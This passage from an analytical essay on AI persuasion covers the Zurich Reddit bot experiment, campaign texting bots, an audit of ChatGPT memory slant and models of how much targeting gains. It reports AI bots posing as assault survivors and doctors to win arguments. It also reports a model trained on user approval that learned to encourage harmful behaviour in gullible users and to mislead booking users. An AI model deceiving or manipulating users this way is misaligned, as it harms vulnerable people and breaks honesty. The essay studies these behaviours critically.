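The human baseline covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who arrived late or made little effort. The bots usually replied early, which Tan and colleagues had found to be a large advantage. The Zurich researchers say their results held after they adjusted for timing. They also compared the bots with individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The personalized replies ranked in the 99th percentile of these users and the generic ones in the 98th, so the bots' lead can't be due entirely to casual commenters lowering the baseline.

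Choosing the best of 16 drafts gave the bots another advantage, since few people write 16 replies and post one. This method is reasonable for testing what a determined persuader could do with these models, but it makes the result a poor guide to how persuasive a single reply from any of them would be.

The discarded posts are more worrying, because they were 55% of the total. Posters who leave their posts up may enjoy the discussion more and give deltas more freely. But deletions could explain only part of the bots' lead, because even if none of the discarded posts had earned a delta, the bots' overall rate would have been about 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline.

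The bots also lied about who they were. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another that said it had been a surrogate mother, in a discussion about banning paid surrogacy. Others posed as doctors and lawyers. Such claims are a kind of evidence that an honest reply often can't match. The researchers didn't randomize which replies contained lies, so we can't tell how many deltas were due to the lies.

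A delta is a rough measure of persuasion. Posters lose nothing by giving one, the forum encourages them to, and they can give one for a small change of view. No one checked later whether the change lasted.

Linch points out that the bots ranked much higher on the live forum than GPT-4o had in OpenAI's test, and takes this as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what models can do. That may be true, but most of the apparent jump could come from how the percentiles were calculated. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich researchers compared users' success rates over many replies. A user's good and bad replies partly cancel out in an average, so users' averages vary less than single replies do. If a fifth of the variation in quality were between people, a model that always wrote 78th-percentile replies would rank at about the 95th percentile among users with 30 replies each.

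### Consent and the fate of the paper

The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned about the experiment only after the researchers had finished collecting data, and told users about it in April 2025. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication.

The researchers apologized for breaking the rules, but argued that telling people would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify doing so without their knowledge. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are talking to other people.

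According to the write-up, the university's ethics committee approved the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. In the prompt for inferring users' traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

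The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication, saying it had no authority to do so. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send the researchers and the university formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, so only a short summary remains, without the full analysis.

The researchers defend the study by pointing to the value of its results, but it was too small to answer its question about personalization. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who ask first. A later study could have forum members agree in advance that some replies over the next few months might come from a model. That would be less realistic, but still much closer to ordinary life than a paid survey.

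### The case that AI persuasion hasn't arrived

The people on r/ChangeMyView weren't paid, but they had asked strangers to change their minds. Most targets of a campaign haven't. In November 2026, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli argued that the large effects from experiments have not appeared in the world (Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The evidence is mostly from the midterms and from foreign influence operations:

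- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly.
- If AI had been changing minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
- When one campaign had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7% replied.
- OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

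The advertising evidence is weak. An ad made with AI is still an ad, and political ads have small effects whoever makes them, while the experiments that produced large effects used conversations. The polls can't show much either, because an effect on the few people who talk to a chatbot would be far too small to see in them. A rough estimate of a campaign's effect on a whole population is

average shift = share who have a conversation × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

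Suppose the tram campaign texts everyone in town, 1% of them have a conversation, and each conversation raises support by 10 points. The town's average support then rises by 0.1 points that day, and by less a month later. A leaflet that half the town reads, and that raises support among its readers by one point, adds 0.5 points. No election poll could distinguish a shift of 0.1 points from a polling error of four points.

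The reply rates and the failed influence operations are better evidence, but they are evidence of limited reach rather than weak arguments. Tadepalli accepts that models win debates and thinks their problem is getting people to listen. Linch reaches a similar view and rates current AI between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion overall. That rating is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch counts skills such as getting attention and building relationships. So neither Tadepalli nor Linch really contradicts the experiments.

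Hackenburg and colleagues discuss the same limits in their study of expert persuaders. A persuader needs access to the places where people talk, and platforms can demand proof that an account belongs to a person. Messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure often matters more. The median conversation in their experiments on opinions lasted 14 minutes, and it is hard to get people to talk that long without paying them. Since most of the effect fades, a campaign may also need repeated conversations with the same people.

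Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. The model's side of a conversation costs almost nothing, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money is spent on reaching people.

Tadepalli also thinks that people who volunteer for a study probably hold their views less firmly than people who don't. That is plausible, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently. If Tadepalli is right, multiplying the laboratory effect by the reply rate would overstate what a campaign gains.

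### Texting voters in 2026

Campaign texting comes closest to the conversations in the experiments. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. These are the published response figures:

| Who reported it | People or texts | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied | About 0.9% |
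| Vector Political, a texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% of texts |
| One midterm campaign | Not given | Replied at all | 1.7% |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The group supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, who won easily, and texted voters it had identified as undecided. If the chatbot had changed the vote of one in twenty people who replied, it would have changed about 500 votes.

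Vector Political also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts, which is hard to reconcile with its number of conversations, though many of those responses may never have turned into a conversation. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that outside campaigns, only 73 of 8,000 people (also about 0.9%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

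In the midterm campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, 10% to 20% of the voters who replied kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people the campaign texted. These voters may well have already agreed with the candidate, or they may enjoy arguing with a machine.

The bots also write differently from the models in the experiments. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, has its bots introduce themselves, write a sentence and ask a question. A bot that writes only a sentence or two leaves out much of the information that seemed to make the models persuasive. Convos's cofounder told Wisconsin Public Radio that the Wisconsin chatbot relied only on material from Defend Our Courts.

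Campaign texting bots can find out what a voter cares about, which o3 rarely tried to do in MindGames. The bots record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "pretty against AI" but used the bots so that voters would feel heard. These conversations may be more useful to a campaign as a survey than as persuasion, though the 1% of voters who reply are unlikely to be typical.

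Some campaigns poll simulated voters and test ads on them instead of using real voters. Republicans have been using a company called Aaru for this, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Users told Axios that Aaru represents an area's voters well and costs much less than polling, but these are customers' impressions, not test results. Research on simulated respondents suggests that such a tool is more reliable for choosing which ad to run than for choosing who should see it.

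The texting figures have no control group, so they measure how many people replied, not how many changed their minds. A trial that randomly chose whom to text would need about 190,000 survey respondents per group to detect an average shift of 0.1 points, under the same assumptions about survey noise as before. It would be much cheaper to wait until voters reply and then randomly assign them to a bot that argues for the candidate or one that only answers questions about how to vote. A few hundred people per group would then be enough, because everyone in the trial would already be in a conversation. This trial would measure persuasion among people who reply, and the campaign already knows how many of them there are.

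In a recent academic project, Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 to use a chatbot that discussed the parties' positions on the issues each person cared about. Macdonald (2026) reports large effects on knowledge, which is encouraging for voter education, but the chatbot wasn't designed to persuade anyone.

New rules in California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant. This may discourage some people from replying, but it probably won't have much effect on those who continue, since studies haven't found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

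### When ChatGPT remembers who is asking

An assistant that people already use every day doesn't have to win their attention. Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is worded. ChatGPT can also remember earlier conversations, so it may have far more information about a user than a campaign does.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers tested whether ChatGPT's memory changes what it tells people about an election. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked political questions from their own accounts. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3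 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans). Neither model was told which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT never answers in exactly the same way twice, so some difference between two answers is to be expected. The researchers allowed for this by subtracting it:

effect of memory = average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

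The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The researchers call these results preliminary.

The shift was usually subtle. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The sources and tone barely changed, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. Some shifts were much larger than average. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it.

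The audit found personalization in a widely used product, but it didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. A slant toward the user's own side would more likely reinforce a view than reverse it. The shifts also go in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so they wouldn't obviously help either party overall. A company that wanted to favor one side could slant all users' answers the same way without knowing anything about them.

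## Working out how much accuracy targeted influence needs

In the largest experiment on personalization, knowing the individual in advance added less than half a point. The models may have been bad at guessing what would persuade each person, a problem that better models would solve. Or people may differ so little in what persuades them that even perfect guesses would add little.

### What a good guess is worth

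Suppose the tram campaign has k leaflets that work equally well on average, though each works better on some residents than on others. Call the difference between a leaflet's effect on one resident and its average effect a *personal deviation*, and let s be the standard deviation of these. A model guesses the deviations, and its guesses have a correlation of r with the true ones. If each resident gets the leaflet with the highest guess instead of a random one, the average effect rises by about

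gain = r × s × c

This is the earlier formula for picking one message for everyone, applied to each person separately. As before, c is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws (1.16 for five leaflets).

Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, derive the formula r × s × c for choices such as whom to hire after an unreliable interview. Here s is the standard deviation of the true deviations, r is their correlation with the guesses, and c is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. If each guess is the true deviation plus random error, the guesses have a standard deviation of s/r, so the highest of k guesses averages c × s/r. But a high guess is partly luck, and the true deviation behind it is on average only r² times as large, which makes it r × s × c.

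With five leaflets, the gains in points are:

| Spread of personal deviations | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 point | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| s = 3 points | 0.70 | 2.09 |

These are illustrations, not estimates. They assume that the deviations and errors are normally distributed and independent from one leaflet to the next, and that the model is equally accurate for every leaflet.

A gain of 0.70 points appears twice in the table, once for a poor model of varied people and once for a good model of similar people. Measuring only the gain can't distinguish these cases, so the small gains measured so far could reflect either one. To find out which, researchers would have to estimate s by testing several messages on many people they know a lot about.

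A digital twin's correlation with survey answers, such as the Columbia twins' 0.20, can't be used as r in the formula, because r concerns how much more one message would move a person than another.

### When the messages are not equally good

Usually one message is better than the others on average, and the campaign could simply send it to everyone. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, work out what personalization adds to that. For two leaflets whose average effects differ by Δ points, their formula, adapted here to imperfect guesses, is

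gain = θ φ(Δ/θ) − Δ[1 − Φ(Δ/θ)], with θ = √2 × r × s

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Let s be 3 points. If the leaflets are equally good, the gain is 0.34 points when r is 0.2 and 1.02 when r is 0.6. If one leaflet is a single point better, the gains fall to 0.05 and 0.59, so weak guesses lose nearly all their value.

Even to get the 0.05, the campaign has to know how unreliable its guesses are and send the weaker leaflet only when the evidence for it outweighs the gap between the two leaflets. If it took guesses with an r of 0.2 at face value, it would do 0.14 points worse than if it sent everyone the better leaflet.

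People can also differ a lot while s is small, if most residents who respond to one leaflet also respond to the others. When each leaflet's effect has a standard deviation of σ across residents, and any two leaflets' effects have a correlation of ρ, s equals σ√(1 − ρ). With a σ of 3 points and a ρ of 0.9, s is only 0.95 points.

Shchetkina and Berman applied their approach to two field experiments that tested text messages encouraging flu shots, one with 22 texts sent to Walmart customers and the other with 19 sent to patients of two American health systems. They used machine learning, trained on the experiments' own results, to choose a text for each person. This improved on the best single text by 4% at Walmart and 18% in the health systems. About a third of people got vaccinated after the best text, so these gains would be roughly one and six percentage points. The six-point gain is surprisingly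 large, since the texts raised vaccination by only 1.8 points on average.

The Walmart experiment had nine times as many people, but the health systems had more relevant data, including whether each patient had been vaccinated before. Shchetkina and Berman calculate that in both experiments, a small reduction in ρ would have helped more than a similar increase in how much people's responses varied. A campaign might therefore gain more from writing leaflets that each appeal to different people than from buying more data.

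The formula can also be used to check surprising results. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) had a model choose among five anti-Biden ads for each participant and compared this with choosing at random. The targeted ads had no average advantage among partisans but an effect of 8.7 points among unaligned voters. With five ads, that implies an r × s of about 7.5, so even a model with an r of 0.6 would need an s of 12.5 points. An s that large is hard to believe because political ads have such small effects, so the subgroup result is more likely due to chance.

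### Routes that need little advance knowledge

A persuader can make up for poor guesses by saying more, as the discussion of claim density suggested. Suppose there are 20 arguments for the tram, and each resident would find three of them convincing. One argument chosen at random has a 15% chance of being one of those three, while ten different arguments chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one. This assumes that the unconvincing arguments do no harm. If three claims chosen for the listener were more persuasive than ten general ones in conversations of the same length, that would cast serious doubt on this explanation.

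The listener can also supply the missing information by objecting. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used a language model at work. When an employee questioned one of the model's answers, the model argued harder for it, even if the answer was wrong. The persuader learns from an objection which of the 20 arguments to answer, without needing a profile. If replies written for someone else persuaded people just as well in the test proposed earlier, the persuasion would not come from answering their objections.

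Choosing whom to approach can increase influence more than choosing what to say. In the example where σ is 3 and ρ is 0.9, a model with an r of 0.2 gains 0.22 points by choosing among five leaflets for each resident. If the campaign had only one leaflet but could predict how strongly each resident would respond to it with the same accuracy, sending it to the tenth with the strongest predicted responses would gain 1.05 points per recipient compared with sending it to random residents. The high correlation between leaflets, which is why choosing among them gains so little, doesn't reduce the gain from choosing recipients.

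Theorists disagree about whom campaigns should target. In simulations by Madsen and Pilditch (2018), described in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, campaigns benefited from approaching voters who already liked the candidate. Eldar and Hidir, in *Political influence through microtargeting*, find that the best targets are groups that favor the opponent. The petition experiments suggest that both can be right, because opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already agree, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Either kind of targeting needs only a rough idea of where someone stands. Targeting would fail if a campaign assigned the message at random and the people a model had picked out responded to it no more than everyone else.

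Trial and error requires even less understanding. A campaign can send different leaflets to random samples and keep the one that works best, without knowing why. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters, who are less political. Testing corrects for that, but detecting a difference of one point takes about 1,900 people per leaflet, under the same assumptions about survey noise as before. Testing is also useful only if the results carry over, so that last month's best leaflet is still better than average this month.

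### Learning from users' approval

Trial and error can also happen during training, without anyone intending to influence people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older model, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to do the harmful thing. The descriptions of that 2% hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

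After training, the model encouraged the 2% of users described as gullible and behaved properly with everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lost it approval from the other 98%, so it scored highest by telling the two groups apart. To do this, it needed very little knowledge of any individual, only one distinction between the groups, and it learned from the feedback how to treat each group. The result also held when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

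Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the change. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting, though, the model stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and began steering them away from booking.

This evidence is limited because the users were simulated and came with clues that made them easy to identify. Real people who reward bad advice may write much like people who don't.

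Later work shows that developers do use feedback from real users, and that this feedback has some of the flaws this problem depends on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions to Meta AI's replies. A model that predicted these reactions sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, so the developers combined it with separate models for helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot used by the public, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot's feedback models could also score well by recognizing the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, instead of judging the reply. Its developers decided not to optimize for user feedback directly and used it only as one score when ranking possible replies.

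Neither paper tested whether vulnerable users got worse treatment. A developer could check by training a model on real feedback and comparing its answers to people who tend to reward flattery with its answers to everyone else. If the model treated both groups alike, that would be good evidence that Williams and colleagues' result depended on their simulation.

### What theories of persuasion predict

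According to the *elaboration likelihood model*, one psychological theory of when a message should fit its reader, people who think hard about a message judge its arguments, while others rely on cues such as who is speaking. A persuader should therefore need to know which reasons careful readers accept, but for inattentive readers, a speaker they identify with may be enough. Matching a message to its readers can also make them read more carefully, which hurts a persuader whose arguments are weak. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which matching backfired.

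Argyle and colleagues used this theory and the idea of customization to predict that, in their 2024 experiments, a generic message would persuade least, a tailored one more, and a conversation more still. They expected *motivational interviewing*, in which GPT-4 drew out people's own reasons to change, to work best, but it was often the weakest. They think the theories may need revising, though they tested only short conversations and one kind of profile.

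The evidence for *message matching*, the theory that messages work better when they fit the audience's characteristics, looks stronger at first. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, values or needs. The average effect was a correlation of 0.20, compared with less than 0.10 for most other kinds of matching. (This correlation measures how much matching helped, so it can't go into the formula as r either.)

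Matching had a larger effect when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, so part of the effect comes from mismatched messages persuading people less. The effect was also larger when researchers created a motive than when they measured one people already had, and larger for matching to a situation than to a person. A chatbot might therefore be able to create a motive and match its message to it without knowing much about the person. For example, it could get someone talking about their children's safety and then present the tram as a way to make the streets safer.

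Two experiments in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* confirm that a mismatched message can actively reduce persuasion. This sets a minimum for useful accuracy. If a match gains g points over a generic message and a mismatch loses l points, tailoring pays only when the chance of a match is above

l/(g + l)

If a mismatched message loses twice as much persuasion as a matched one gains, relative to a generic message, the persuader has to be right two times in three. If people are split into two groups at the midpoint of a trait, that accuracy requires a correlation of 0.5 between the predicted and true trait. Predictions from digital traces typically fall well short of that, so a persuader relying on them would do better to send everyone the generic message.

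Message matching would be in serious trouble if messages matched to motives that researchers had measured accurately did no better than good generic ones.

### What months of conversation might add

All this evidence comes from brief interactions, mostly with models that had little information about the person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns that a model familiar with someone's values and weaknesses could learn exactly which arguments work on them. Over a long period, it might also change what the person wants. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing professor Jake Teeny raises a similar concern, noting that people confide in chatbots and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal more. He also says that, for now, AI is more useful for targeting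 ads than for personalizing messages.

The formula shows how much time could matter. Suppose each conversation gives a model a separate guess about which arguments will move someone, with an r of 0.2. If the errors are independent, averaging n guesses gives

r = √[0.04n / (1 + 0.04(n − 1))]

After 25 conversations, r is 0.71. With five messages and an s of 3 points, the gain rises from 0.70 points to about 2.5. But the errors probably aren't independent, because someone who never mentions transport in the first conversation may not mention it in the next 24 either. Park and colleagues also found that removing most of an interview barely reduced their twins' accuracy, which suggests that extra conversation soon adds little new information.

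Some researchers have begun to study longer contact. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people discussed the same topic, such as climate change or math anxiety, with one of four models over four weeks. That is much closer to ordinary use than a single chat, though still far from a year of confiding in an assistant. The best evidence would come from extending the test of chat histories proposed earlier to several months. If an assistant that remembered people were still no better at persuading them, the argument that short experiments understate the danger would be much weaker.

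### One person and one attempt

Most of the routes above work because the persuader can fail with nearly everyone and still succeed overall. A persuader who wants secret help from an official, or a decision that would get the official fired, may not be able to risk failing.

Suppose 0.5% of officials would cooperate if approached, 10% would report the approach, and the rest would ignore it. If reports had no consequences, a persuader who approached 1,000 officials would have a 99% chance of finding at least one who would help. If the first report ends the attempt, the chance of success is

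p/(p + q) = 0.5/(0.5 + 10) ≈ 5%

where p and q are the chances of cooperation and of a report. If only one particular official will do, it is 0.5%. The persuader then can't learn from failures on other people, and even a question meant to find out what the official wants might give the plan away. This is where knowing the person in advance should matter most. Predicting who would report the approach may be as valuable as predicting who would agree.

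The persuader may still need only fairly simple information. Knowing the official's debts, powers and existing sympathies could matter more than a subtle reading of character, and a large enough bribe might work on many people. A persuader who could use any of several officials would also need less insight than one who depended on a single person.

The closest experimental evidence is about petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the effects they found on signing comparable to those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, and in many cases larger. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, and the researchers needed only an average effect across many people. MindGames is closer to targeted influence in one respect, because a single wrong fact could lose the game.

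Researchers could study the harder case safely by paying people to play employees who earn a bonus for reporting improper requests. Each model would get an accurate profile of the participant, a stranger's profile or no profile, and would then try to persuade the participant to help. If the accurate profile made no difference even in this case, it would be hard to argue that this kind of influence depends on knowing the individual.
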